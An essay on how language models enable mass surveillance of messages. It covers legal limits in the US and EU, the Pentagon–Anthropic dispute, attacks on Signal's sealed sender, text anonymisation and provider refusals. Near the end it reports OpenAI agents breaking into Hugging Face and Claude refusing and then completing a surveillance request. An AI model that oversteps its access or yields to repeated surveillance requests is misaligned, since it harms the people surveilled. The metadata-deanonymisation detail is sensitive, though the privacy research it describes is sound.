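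Fear of surveillance may also wear off. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance*, argue that constant monitoring makes people follow everyday rules because they police themselves and watch one another. They expect this effect to weaken as people get used to the monitoring and reassess the risk. Surveillance would then deter people less, but it would probably give the government better data because they would write more openly.

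People cannot disguise their old messages once a government has a copy. A model could analyze ten years of saved chats, including what people wrote when they thought no one was looking. The first use of such a system could therefore be its most revealing, and a new government that inherited its predecessor's archive would be especially well placed to purge opponents. But some of the opinions in those chats would be years out of date, and the model could not reliably identify who had changed their minds.

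People who change how they communicate to avoid surveillance can hide their doubts more easily than they can organize. Someone who despises the government never has to write that down, but people who want to hold a protest have to tell others where and when. They can do it in code or face to face, but this reaches fewer people and takes longer. In the example of the ten protesters, the second person joins only after learning that the first has acted. If people are too afraid of surveillance to spread that news, the government has stopped the protest without finding out what any of the ten believed.

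## What limits does the law set?

American and European law restricts how governments obtain private messages much more than what they may infer from messages they already hold. An agency usually needs a judge's permission to get someone's emails, but if it already has a million emails, it may not need permission to use a language model to infer which of the writers are disloyal. The main exceptions are a 1974 US statute on records of political activity and the European Union's data protection rules for police. Both have gaps, especially for intelligence services.

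A legal limit can apply when an agency collects messages, when it analyses them or when it acts on the result.

### Collection in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. To read private messages, police usually need a warrant, which a judge issues only with probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. The Supreme Court decided in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) that this protection doesn't cover the numbers people dial. Police investigating a robbery had asked the phone company to record the numbers a suspect called from home. The Court ruled that this was not a search, because he had voluntarily given the numbers to the company. Lawyers call this reasoning the third-party doctrine.

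Congress made a similar distinction between content and metadata in the statutes that govern criminal investigations:

| What investigators want | What they generally need |
|---|---|
| Calls or messages, intercepted live | A wiretap order, which requires probable cause and a reason why ordinary methods won't work |
| Stored emails and chats | A warrant |
| Stored records of whom someone emailed | A court order, based on specific facts that make the records relevant |
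| Numbers a phone dials, recorded live | A court order, which the judge must issue if the government certifies that they are relevant |
| Past records of who phoned whom | A subpoena, which needs no judge |

Police would therefore not need a judge's approval to find out whom Omar, from the invented office, rings every evening, but they would need a warrant to read his chat with Lena.

The NSA relied on the third-party doctrine when it collected Americans' phone records in bulk for contact chaining. It cited Section 215 of the Patriot Act as its statutory authority, which covered records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. A secret court had accepted that practically everyone's records were relevant. Edward Snowden, a former contractor, exposed the programme in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the statute didn't authorise it.

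Congress ended the bulk collection that year. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request those within two hops of an approved target. The narrower system still produced about 434 million call records in 2018, including duplicates, from only 11 targets. The NSA abandoned it in 2019 after phone companies had repeatedly sent the agency records it had no right to receive, and the legal authority for the system expired in March 2020.

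The Supreme Court has since narrowed the third-party doctrine for location data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that the government conducts a search when it obtains as little as seven days of a phone's location records from a wireless carrier, according to *Every Phone Leaves a Trail* (2026), a law firm's summary. The Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. Police investigating the robbery of a Virginia credit union had used a geofence warrant, which demands data on all phones near a place at a particular time. Google eventually gave them Okello Chatrie's name and about two hours of his location history.

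The government argued that two hours was too short to matter and that Chatrie had chosen to turn the feature on, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). The Supreme Court rejected both arguments 6–3. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

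*Chatrie* did not overrule *Smith*, so police still don't need a warrant for call records. But Kagan's reasoning could easily apply to them, since phoning people is as ordinary as using a map, and years of call records can reveal a person's partner, friends and illnesses. The counterargument is that a list of phone numbers is less intrusive than a minute-by-minute record of someone's movements. According to the UNC School of Government, the ruling casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information generally.

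The ruling will probably not help Chatrie himself. Courts usually let prosecutors use evidence that police obtained in good faith under a warrant, even if the warrant turns out to be defective. The government can therefore keep everything it has already collected, even after a court limits collection.

### Buying data instead

An agency can avoid some of these rules by buying data. Federal law forbids phone companies and messaging services from voluntarily giving customers' records to the government, but it doesn't cover most data brokers, who gather similar information from apps and advertisers. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* reports that agencies think *Carpenter* applies only when they force a company to hand over records, not when they buy them.

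The Department of Defense admits that it buys such data but hasn't revealed how much. Motherboard reported in 2020 that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly paid for access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. The database sometimes includes people's browsing histories and the contents of their communications, so this legal gap extends beyond metadata.

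Supporters of allowing purchases argue that the Fourth Amendment restrains government force, and the government isn't forcing anyone when it buys something that an advertiser could also buy. Critics respond that the person whose data is for sale loses the same privacy either way, and that the government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest them. Kagan's opinion in *Chatrie* gives critics some support because it rejects the idea that companies can freely pass users' information to the government, although the case concerned a warrant rather than a sale.

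Congress could settle the matter. In 2024, the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop agencies from buying certain data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The Senate never took it up. A similar bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, is pending.

### Section 702

The rules are looser for spying on foreigners abroad. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let agencies collect foreigners' messages through American phone and internet companies without a separate court order for each target. It covered hundreds of thousands of people a year, according to Michigan Public (2026). When a target and an American exchange messages, the agencies get the American's side of the exchange too.

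Surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) continues in late 2026, although the law has expired. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that Section 702 expired automatically on 12 June 2026, but that existing court orders remain valid for up to a year from their issue. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, puts the end date for these orders at 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

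Some senior Democrats want to renew the law before the new Congress meets in January 2027. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to do this through the annual defence bill. Senator Ron Wyden and other critics want major reforms first, including a warrant requirement.

One pending bill would require a warrant to search the collected messages using "U.S. person terms", such as an American's name or email address. This would limit analysis, but it suits keyword searches better than language models. An official could ask a model which people in the database are losing faith in the government without entering anyone's name. Unless Congress defines a search more broadly, that question might not need a warrant, even though the answer is a list of Americans.

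### Collection in Europe

European courts recognised earlier than American ones that contact records are sensitive. An EU law required phone and internet companies to keep everyone's records for between six months and two years. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck it down in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), reasoning that such records, taken together, can reveal people's habits, movements and social relationships even without the content of their communications.

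Several governments kept similar national laws, and the Court restricted those too. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it ruled that a country may order companies to keep everyone's contact and location records only while it faces a real and serious threat to national security that is either present or foreseeable. To fight serious crime, it may order them to keep the records of particular groups or places. In *Prokuratuur* (2021), an Estonian case, the Court ruled that police may use records that reveal details of someone's private life only to fight serious crime or prevent serious threats to public security. A court or other independent body must approve this first, and a prosecutor running the investigation isn't independent enough.

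The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that EU law still applies when a government makes companies keep or hand over data, even for national security, but mostly doesn't apply when the government's intelligence service intercepts the data itself.

The European Court of Human Rights partly fills this gap. It is a separate court with jurisdiction over 46 countries, including the United Kingdom. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), it allowed governments to intercept messages in bulk but found that Britain's former system violated the right to privacy. No independent body had approved the interception, and staff needed no special permission to search for a named person. The Court also doubted that collecting contact data is necessarily less intrusive than collecting content, partly because governments can use contact data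 to map social networks.

The judges divided bulk interception into four stages: collecting messages, filtering them with search terms, having analysts examine the results, and keeping or sharing what they find. They thought the intrusion grew at each stage, and so did the need for safeguards. This view assumed most messages would never reach an analyst. A language model can examine every message at the filtering stage, so the greatest intrusion may now happen before the strongest safeguards apply.

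EU lawmakers have also debated whether messaging services should scan private messages for child sexual abuse. The European Commission proposed in 2022 to let authorities order such scanning, including on encrypted services. In November 2025 the member states' governments agreed on a weaker version, which would let companies scan but not force them to. A temporary law that allowed voluntary scanning was due to expire on 3 April 2026, and the Commission had proposed a two-year extension.

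Part of the original proposal involves inferring relationships. To detect adults who groom children, a program has to infer from a chat what one person wants from another. Because grooming is rare, even a program with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent could flag far more innocent conversations than real cases.

### Limits on analysis

American courts have mostly held that a search happens when the government obtains information, so further analysis of lawfully obtained information usually isn't a new search. There are exceptions. A warrant to look for evidence of theft on a suspect's phone doesn't entitle police to search it for his political opinions. In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York said that searching through messages collected under Section 702 for information about a particular American could need its own justification, and a trial judge in the same case later ruled that the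 FBI should have had a warrant.

The Privacy Act of 1974 comes closest to a general ban. Congress passed it after Watergate and revelations about political surveillance. It forbids federal agencies to keep records of "how any individual exercises rights guaranteed by the First Amendment", which include free speech and assembly, unless a statute expressly authorises the record, the person agrees, or the record is relevant to an authorised law enforcement activity. In 2019 another federal appeals court ordered the FBI to delete a memo about an anti-war website under the Act. But the Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, and the law enforcement exception is broad.

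In 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in national security that banned agencies from using AI to profile people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights. With some exceptions, it also banned inferring a person's emotional state from data about them. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center and other critics thought such rules relied too much on agencies policing themselves. The Trump administration rescinded the framework on 5 June 2026. According to Just Security, its replacement requires AI use to respect civil liberties and privacy law but doesn't specify how. More detailed rules were due in September 2026.

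Separate rules from 2024 require intelligence agencies to protect "sensitive" data they buy. But each agency decides which data is sensitive and whether to apply safeguards such as requiring written justifications or deleting Americans' details. The rules also don't address what a language model could infer from data that looks harmless.

The EU regulates analysis more directly. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court of Justice considered a French law that let intelligence services run algorithms over everyone's contact and location data to find possible terrorists. The Court allowed such analysis only during a serious threat to national security, with independent review. The algorithms' criteria must be specific and reliable, and can't rest on sensitive characteristics alone. A person must check each match before the authorities act against anyone.

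The Court explained the need for such checks in a 2022 ruling on airline passenger data. Human reviewers found that at least five out of six people flagged by automated screening in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. The judges also ruled out systems that change their own criteria without human review, and warned that people can't effectively challenge a match that nobody can explain. A language model that stays fixed after training doesn't change its own criteria, but its results can be just as hard to explain.

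EU data protection law gives extra protection to data that reveals political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health or sexual orientation. In Case C-184/20 (2022), the EU Court of Justice extended this protection to data that reveals such facts only indirectly. Lithuania required the heads of some publicly funded organisations to declare their interests online, including their partner's name. The Court held that the name was sensitive because a reader could work out someone's sexual orientation from it by "comparison or deduction".

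A language model that infers Omar's politics from his remarks about religion and cars makes the same kind of deduction. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the Court added that this protection applies whether or not the information is correct, so a model that wrongly describes Omar as a radical is still handling sensitive data about him.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some inferences outright. Its main prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and several sound as if they would cover loyalty screening:

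| Prohibited use of AI | Would it cover a model that reads messages? |
|---|---|
| Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Not from text |
| Sorting people by political opinions, religion or union membership using biometric data | Not from text |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits | Only if the model predicts crime rather than disloyalty |
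| Scoring people on their behaviour or character in a way that leads to unfair treatment | Possibly, if a loyalty score costs someone a job or benefit |

The first two bans depend on biometric data, meaning data about physical or behavioural characteristics such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. Under the Commission's guidelines, the workplace ban doesn't cover emotions inferred from what someone writes. The ban therefore stops an employer in the EU from using AI to detect anger in Lena's voice, but not in her emails.

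The EU AI Act classifies as high-risk many systems that evaluate workers or help police profile suspects. Their makers and users will have to meet requirements on accuracy, documentation and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The Act does not apply to AI that a government uses only for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs it.

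### Freedom of association

Americans also have a constitutional right to associate with one another, which could limit both collection and analysis. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled that Alabama couldn't force the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership lists, because exposure would discourage people from joining. Members had lost jobs and faced threats when others learned of their membership.

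The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg applied this principle to contact records in *Freedom of Association in a Networked World* (2008). A government that can map who communicates with whom can make its own list of a group's members. It may find a group before its members think of themselves as one. Strandburg called this mapping relational surveillance and argued that the government should have to show a strong enough reason for it to satisfy the First Amendment, even when the Fourth Amendment doesn't require a warrant.

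Her argument applies even more strongly to language models than to phone records. A model that reads Lena's messages can detect that she is recruiting Omar and Tom, while a call log shows only that she contacted them. But courts haven't adopted her approach as a general rule. The court that ruled against the NSA's phone programme in 2015 relied on the statute and didn't decide the constitutional questions.

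People also struggle to get courts to hear such cases. During the Vietnam War, the US Army ran about 1,500 agents who watched civil rights and anti-war groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to this surveillance because the plaintiffs complained only that its existence discouraged them from speaking, and they needed to show a more specific harm. Someone flagged by a secret model may never learn of it, and so may be unable to show any harm.

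### Limits on use

Some laws restrict what an agency or employer can do to people after a model has flagged them. American police can't arrest someone without probable cause. Courts have never defined probable cause as a percentage, but a list on which fewer than one name in 100 is correct would plainly not meet the standard. Other consequences require much less evidence. Just Security mentions extra scrutiny at the border, the loss of immigration benefits and a place on a watchlist that is almost impossible to challenge.

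American employers can generally read messages on their own systems, especially if staff have agreed to a policy that allows it. But federal labour law protects most private-sector employees who act together to improve their working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. Lena and Omar's plan to tell Ruth that the deadline is impossible would probably count. Firing them for it could be illegal even if the company had read their chat legally. Managers don't have this protection, and an employee who is disaffected but plans nothing with anyone may not have it either.

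Public employees have some additional protection. The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish them for their opinions, and civil service law forbids personnel decisions based on political affiliation. If the Environmental Protection Agency used AI to find staff hostile to Trump, which is unconfirmed, these rules restricted what it could do with the results.

European employers have to justify the monitoring itself. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had read an engineer's messages to his brother and fiancée on a work account and fired him for personal use of the account. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy because they had not checked whether the company had told him in advance how far the monitoring would go, whether it had a good reason, and whether something less intrusive would have worked. Under this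 test, an employer would find it hard to defend secretly using a model to read everyone's chats and identify disloyal employees.

China also has privacy laws on paper. Its constitution protects private correspondence, except when the authorities need to inspect it for state security or a criminal investigation. A 2021 data protection law bars government bodies from collecting more personal information than their duties require. But a 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and the courts answer to the Communist Party. The limits on how the state can use the information are also much weaker, because some criticism of the government is a crime. Companies that misuse customers' data can face serious penalties, but citizens have little chance of stopping the police from screening messages for disloyalty.

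### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

When the US Department of Defense began using Anthropic's models, its contract included a limit that the law didn't clearly provide. Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and some offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this limit as purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce it technically or see directly how the department used the models.

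In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that a model might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and the department had no interest in it, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

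Both sides could therefore oppose "mass surveillance" and still disagree about what the Pentagon could do. As Just Security points out, the Pentagon doesn't count buying data from brokers as mass surveillance, and the government doesn't count foreign intelligence programmes that also collect Americans' messages. Under those definitions, the Pentagon could keep a promise to obey the law and still use a model to profile millions of Americans from purchased data.

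On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". OpenAI says its agreement bans mass domestic surveillance, but how much the ban prevents depends on how that term is defined.

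Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two statutes to designate it a supply chain risk. On 27 August the California court ruled mostly in Anthropic's favour. The judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, although the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so it wouldn't perform some national security tasks, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

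The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

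These cases are about how the government may treat a supplier, and they don't settle whether the government may use AI to analyse Americans' data in bulk. The argument for letting companies set limits is that they can do so long before Congress acts and know where their models are unreliable. The argument against is that elected officials, not companies, should decide how the military uses its tools. Thayer argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier who keeps control over lawful uses makes military planning uncertain.

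Even people who agree with Anthropic's limits have reason to want them written into law. A contract binds only the company and its customer, who can renegotiate it in private. The people under surveillance usually can't enforce it, and the government can switch to a supplier that sets fewer limits.

### A list of the disaffected

Suppose an agency lawfully holds the messages of 10,000 people and asks a model to list those who are disaffected with the government. It hasn't decided what to do with the list. The answer depends on which rule applies:

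| Rule | Does it forbid making the list? |
|---|---|
| US Fourth Amendment | Usually not, unless the agency got the messages under a warrant for something else |
| US freedom of association | Unsettled, and hard to enforce if the list is secret |
| US Privacy Act | Yes, for a record of citizens' political speech, unless an exception applies |
| EU data protection rules for police | Yes, unless the list is strictly necessary and the law authorises it |
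| EU AI Act | Usually not, if the model reads only text |
| European Convention on Human Rights | Not automatically, but the agency needs a legal basis, safeguards and a good enough reason |

In the United States, the Privacy Act is the law most likely to prohibit the inference itself. But it covers records an agency keeps, so an official who reads the model's answer on a screen and saves nothing might not break it. An agency could also argue that it was looking for threats, which would bring the list closer to the Act's law enforcement exception. President Trump's 2025 memorandum on domestic terrorism has made that argument easier. According to Just Security, the memorandum is so broad that it could cover groups that merely hold opinions opposed to the administration's.

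In the EU, a police force would have more trouble. Disaffection with the government is a political opinion, and after Case C-184/20 the police could hardly argue that it is unprotected because the messages don't state it openly. They would have to show that a list of everyone disaffected was strictly necessary, which seems nearly impossible if they suspect no particular crime. An intelligence service that had intercepted the messages itself would mostly escape these rules and the AI Act, but it would still have to follow national law and the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows bulk interception if there are enough safeguards.

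If the agency instead asked who was disaffected with their employer, the strongest rules in both systems might not apply, because Omar's complaint about his company isn't obviously a political opinion.

### Should the law forbid the inference itself?

The main argument for such a rule is that limits on collection aren't enough by themselves. A judge who approves a wiretap considers why the police want to hear certain conversations, but can't foresee everything people might ask a model about them ten years later. Limits on use also come too late to prevent some harms. People who expect a model to judge their loyalty may stop writing honestly or joining groups, even if the agency never acts on its list of people judged disloyal. That list would probably also include many loyal people, since no published test has shown that models can judge loyalty from real messages.

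One objection to restricting inference is that it can't be separated from reading. A detective who reads a gang's messages will form an opinion about which member might testify against the others, and few people would want to forbid that. A counterintelligence officer looking for a spy has to ask who might be disloyal. In the United States, the Supreme Court has treated creating and sharing information as a form of speech, so a ban on inferences by private companies could also conflict with free speech, though government agencies would not have that protection.

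Another objection is that nobody could enforce the rule, because an inference can leave no trace. This objection is stronger when a person makes the inference than when a model does. Nobody can inspect a detective's thoughts, but an agency can log every question its staff ask a model, and an inspector can read the log. A secret service could still fail to keep the log or hide it, so the rule would work best where courts and inspectors already have real power.

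A narrower rule would avoid many of the difficulties by forbidding agencies to search large numbers of people's messages for opinions or loyalty unless they already had a specific reason to suspect each person. The detective could still read the gang's messages, and the counterintelligence officer could still investigate the 12 people who had access to a leaked document. Neither could ask a model to find everyone in the country who might betray it. The rule would have to cover purchased data and intelligence services, the largest gaps in present law, and governments would resist it most strongly there. Schneier thinks lawmakers could prohibit mass spying but doubts they will, since they have done so little to limit mass surveillance.

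## What can people and providers do to prevent it?

People can hide what their messages say much more easily than they can hide whom they write to. Encryption keeps a messaging service from reading a chat, but either person's phone can still expose it, and disguising the pattern of contact requires time, data or servers. AI companies can refuse to help with surveillance and ban customers who attempt it, but to do so they have to monitor their users, and they can't stop anyone who runs a model privately.

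### End-to-end encryption

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's phone so that only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. If Lena and Omar, from the invented office, used an encrypted app on their own phones, neither their employer nor the app's operator could read their plan for Thursday in transit. The operator could still see that Lena wrote to Omar at 9:11, so every method that uses only contact records would still work.

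Encryption also stops protecting messages once a device has unscrambled them. The hackers who linked an extra device to Ukrainian officials' WhatsApp accounts got whole conversations without breaking any encryption. An AI assistant can get similar access with the user's permission. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, calls AI agents an existential threat to secure messaging (Nolan, 2025, *Signal's president warns AI agents are an existential threat*). According to the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, if Apple or Google built an online assistant into the phone's operating system and let it read texts, Signal's developers could do nothing to keep those texts private.

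A model that runs entirely on the phone would avoid sending messages elsewhere, but it works best on expensive hardware. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp sends messages to Meta's servers and handles them in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The ACLU points out that researchers have extracted secret keys from such hardware, and an attack called Battering RAM used cheap equipment to read supposedly encrypted memory. These attacks suggest that Meta could read the messages if it wanted to or if a government forced it to, though they are not evidence that it has done so.

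### Sealed sender

Signal has also tried to hide some metadata. *Technology preview* (jlund, 2018), a post on Signal's blog, compared an ordinary message to a parcel with both addresses on the outside. With the sealed sender feature, the phone puts the sender's identity inside the encrypted part and sends the message without logging in, so the server learns only where to deliver it. The phone also supplies a token that the recipient shares with contacts, which keeps strangers from using the feature to send spam.

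In *Improving Signal's Sealed Sender* (2021), Martiny, Kaptchuk and colleagues showed that this protection fails when two people keep writing to each other. When Lena writes to Omar, his phone automatically returns a delivery receipt, usually within about a second and a half, and users can't turn these receipts off. The server therefore delivers an anonymous message to Omar and, moments later, another to Lena. Many other people receive messages at the same moment, but they are mostly different people each time.

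The attack keeps a score for every user. A user gains a point for receiving a message just after Omar does, and loses a point for receiving one during a randomly chosen moment of the same length. Someone who is always getting messages gains and loses points about equally, while Lena's score keeps rising. In a simulation with a million users, the attack identified Lena within five messages if she was the only person writing to Omar. If five others were also writing to him, it needed about 60 moments, half of them chosen at random.

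A larger crowd offers little extra cover. Suppose a service has m users, b of whom write to Omar. Each of the b has a chance t of receiving a message just after he does and a chance r of receiving one at a random moment. Martiny and colleagues proved that the attack finds all b with probability at least p after this many moments of each kind:

4 / (t − r)<sup>2</sup> × [ln m + ln b + ln(1 / (1 − p))].

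If Lena is Omar's only correspondent and t − r is close to 1, the formula guarantees a 95 percent chance of success after about 67 moments of each kind among a million users, and after about 95 moments of each kind among a billion. Far fewer were enough in the simulations because the formula includes a margin for bad luck.

All of this is theory and simulation because the researchers had no access to Signal's servers. They don't believe anyone is using the attack, and they note that other services don't even try to hide the sender. A conference *Poster* (2023) later extended the attack from pairs to whole groups.

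Martiny and colleagues also proposed a fix. Lena would open a temporary anonymous mailbox and tell Omar, in a sealed message, to reply there. His replies would then go to a mailbox whose owner the server doesn't know. They estimated that preventing abuse of the system would cost about $40 a month in computing for ten million new mailboxes a day, but they did not build the fix into Signal's app.

Receipts also leak information to outsiders. *Careless Whisper* (2024) describes how someone who isn't in a person's contacts can trigger receipts from that person's WhatsApp or Signal app without any visible sign, and so build a profile of when the phone is active.

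### Delays and dummy messages

Delaying the receipts makes the attack slower but doesn't stop it. Even with an hour's delay, which would make receipts almost useless, the attack on a service with 500,000 users would need only about 60 messages from Lena.

A stronger defence is for every phone to send and receive the same amount of data all the time, filling the gaps with dummy messages, so that an observer can't tell when anyone is really writing. If each phone sent one kilobyte every second, it would use about 2.6 gigabytes a month. Sending one kilobyte a minute would use about 43 megabytes, but a message would wait half a minute on average before it left the phone. *SoK on Performance Bounds in Anonymous Communication* (2020) describes this as a trilemma, in which a system can combine any two of low delay, low data use and strong anonymity, but not all three.

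Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Metadata-private Messaging without Coordination* that most existing designs require two people to arrange a conversation in advance and don't let them talk to anyone else until it ends. One widely used method of arranging conversations takes several minutes each time and uses tens of gigabytes of data a month. The Groove system avoids this step by keeping a channel open to every friend, but it allows only 50 friends per user and needs 50 million channels for a million users.

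Jiang and colleagues' own system, PingPong, sends every user the same volume of notifications, and each user's phone then fetches any waiting messages from a store that hides which messages were fetched. With 32 servers and 50,000 users online, 99 percent of notifications arrived within a second. PingPong relies on the kind of trusted hardware that the ACLU criticises. It also doesn't hide who is using the system, and it can't protect Lena from an attacker who controls Omar's account.

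### Deleting messages

With disappearing messages, an app deletes each message from both phones after a set time, so a model can't read it later. The short record that remains should also reveal less, since GPT-4o guessed Reddit users' politics much better from all their texts together than from single ones.

Deletion works only if nobody has made a copy. Omar can photograph his screen, and his computer may save screenshots automatically. Whittaker told 404 Media that one such feature, Microsoft's Recall, captured messages in Signal's desktop app. After a backlash, Microsoft said it would turn Recall off by default.

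Services can also keep fewer records about their users. Signal says it stores no record of its users' contacts, conversation lists or group memberships. A service can't hand over or lose records it never kept, although some laws require companies to keep them. But a government that already records traffic as it passes doesn't need the service's records.

### Rewriting the text

A company or researcher who wants to share messages can have a language model rewrite them first. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which one model guesses personal traits from a text and explains which clues it used, then another rewrites the text to remove those clues, and the two repeat this for several rounds. The researchers tested the method on comments by 426 Reddit users, looking at traits such as age, job and location. GPT-4 guessed 86.7 percent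 of the traits correctly from the original comments, 66.3 percent after a commercial Microsoft tool had masked identifying details, and 41.6 percent after five rounds of rewriting. People also found the rewritten comments much more readable than the masked ones.

Unlike GPT-4 in that test, newer attackers can search the web. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews from public facts about real people and had models try to name those people. They then masked names and places in a sample of interviews that the models could identify, and at least one model could still identify 85.3 percent of them. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved the average success rate, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. Wen and Li did not test Staab's method, which removes more than names and places.

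Rewriting a text to protect one person may leave others exposed. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of Staab's method to 144 human rights judgments, which mention about four people each. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote them to protect the person who brought the case, it hid 47.2 percent of that person's details but only 36.2 percent of everyone's. In short online posts, the other people were mostly better protected than the author. For instance, changing "Married life with Lisa" to "Life with others" also protects Lisa.

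No published test appears to have measured how well rewriting hides a tie between two correspondents. Oh and colleagues include a "relationship" category, but it refers to marital status. A model can often remove a clue to a trait, such as the name of a regional dish, without spoiling the message. Ties are probably harder to hide because the clue is often the point of the message. For example, Ruth's request for the figures by noon suggests that she has authority over Omar, but a rewrite must keep the request if she is to get the figures.

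Using vaguer words may not help much either. In *Beyond PII* (2025), a tool changed "my wife" to "a family member", and ChatGPT still inferred that the writer had a family. In Zhang and colleagues' video transcripts, removing words such as "boss" did little to stop a model from judging power. Rewriting also doesn't change when or how often messages are sent, and Omar can rewrite only his own messages.

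### Refusals and bans

AI companies can forbid surveillance in their terms of use, train their models to refuse it and close the accounts of people who try it. In the known cases, these measures gave only partial protection. Claude refused one request from a user linked to China's security services but carried out a later one, and banning the consultant behind Mali's Lakana 360 did not shut the platform down.

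Wen and Li tested a related safeguard by adding privacy instructions to the models' prompts. Correct identifications fell from 75.1 to 21.6 percent, a larger drop than masking or false details produced. But in 37 percent of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found it while searching, and 58 percent still described what made the person distinctive. A company that checked only the final answers would overestimate the protection, because anyone who could see the search results might still have the name.

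People who run their own model can leave such instructions out. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, two open-weight models that anyone can download, were among the five strongest attackers in Wen and Li's main test. Each of the five identified between 47 and 48.3 percent of the people. Refusals by commercial models therefore do little to stop an intelligence service with its own servers. They are more of an obstacle to a jealous partner or a small employer, who may not have the skill or hardware to run their own model.

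### Watching the users

A company can ban people for surveillance only if it notices what they are doing, which usually means analysing their conversations. Signal's creator, Moxie Marlinspike, objects to this. In an interview published in November 2026, he accused AI companies of building a machinery of mass surveillance "larger and more efficient than any other" in history (Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds 'a machinery of mass surveillance'*). He said they score everything users do for "badness" and send the worst cases to human reviewers.

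The historical comparison is rhetorical and not based on measurement, but the danger is plausible. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) found personal information in 34.5 percent of 1.24 million messages from complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people. A system that scores such messages for signs of violence could also score them for disloyalty if a government demanded it.

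The case for monitoring is also strong. Most of what outsiders know about AI-assisted spying in Syria, Mali and Iran comes from Anthropic's examination of its users' activity. Monitoring can also reveal plans for violence. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, after discussing the attack with ChatGPT. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* (2026), OpenAI had chosen not to alert the authorities, and many Canadians asked why.

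Automatic reporting would flag mostly innocent people, because so few users are planning attacks. Suppose 100 of a company's 100 million users are planning one. A monitor that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of everyone else would flag 90 of the 100 and about 100,000 innocent people. Somebody would have to read the flagged users' chats before calling the police, and Marlinspike objects to that reading.

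Marlinspike would rather monitor the models. Companies would train narrow models that each detect one kind of bad behaviour, and use them to check the general ones. This suits cases where a model misbehaves on its own, such as the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It suits surveillance less well, because a model that maps a dissident's friends may be doing what its user asked. A monitor could stop the model without reporting the user, but the user could then try again elsewhere.

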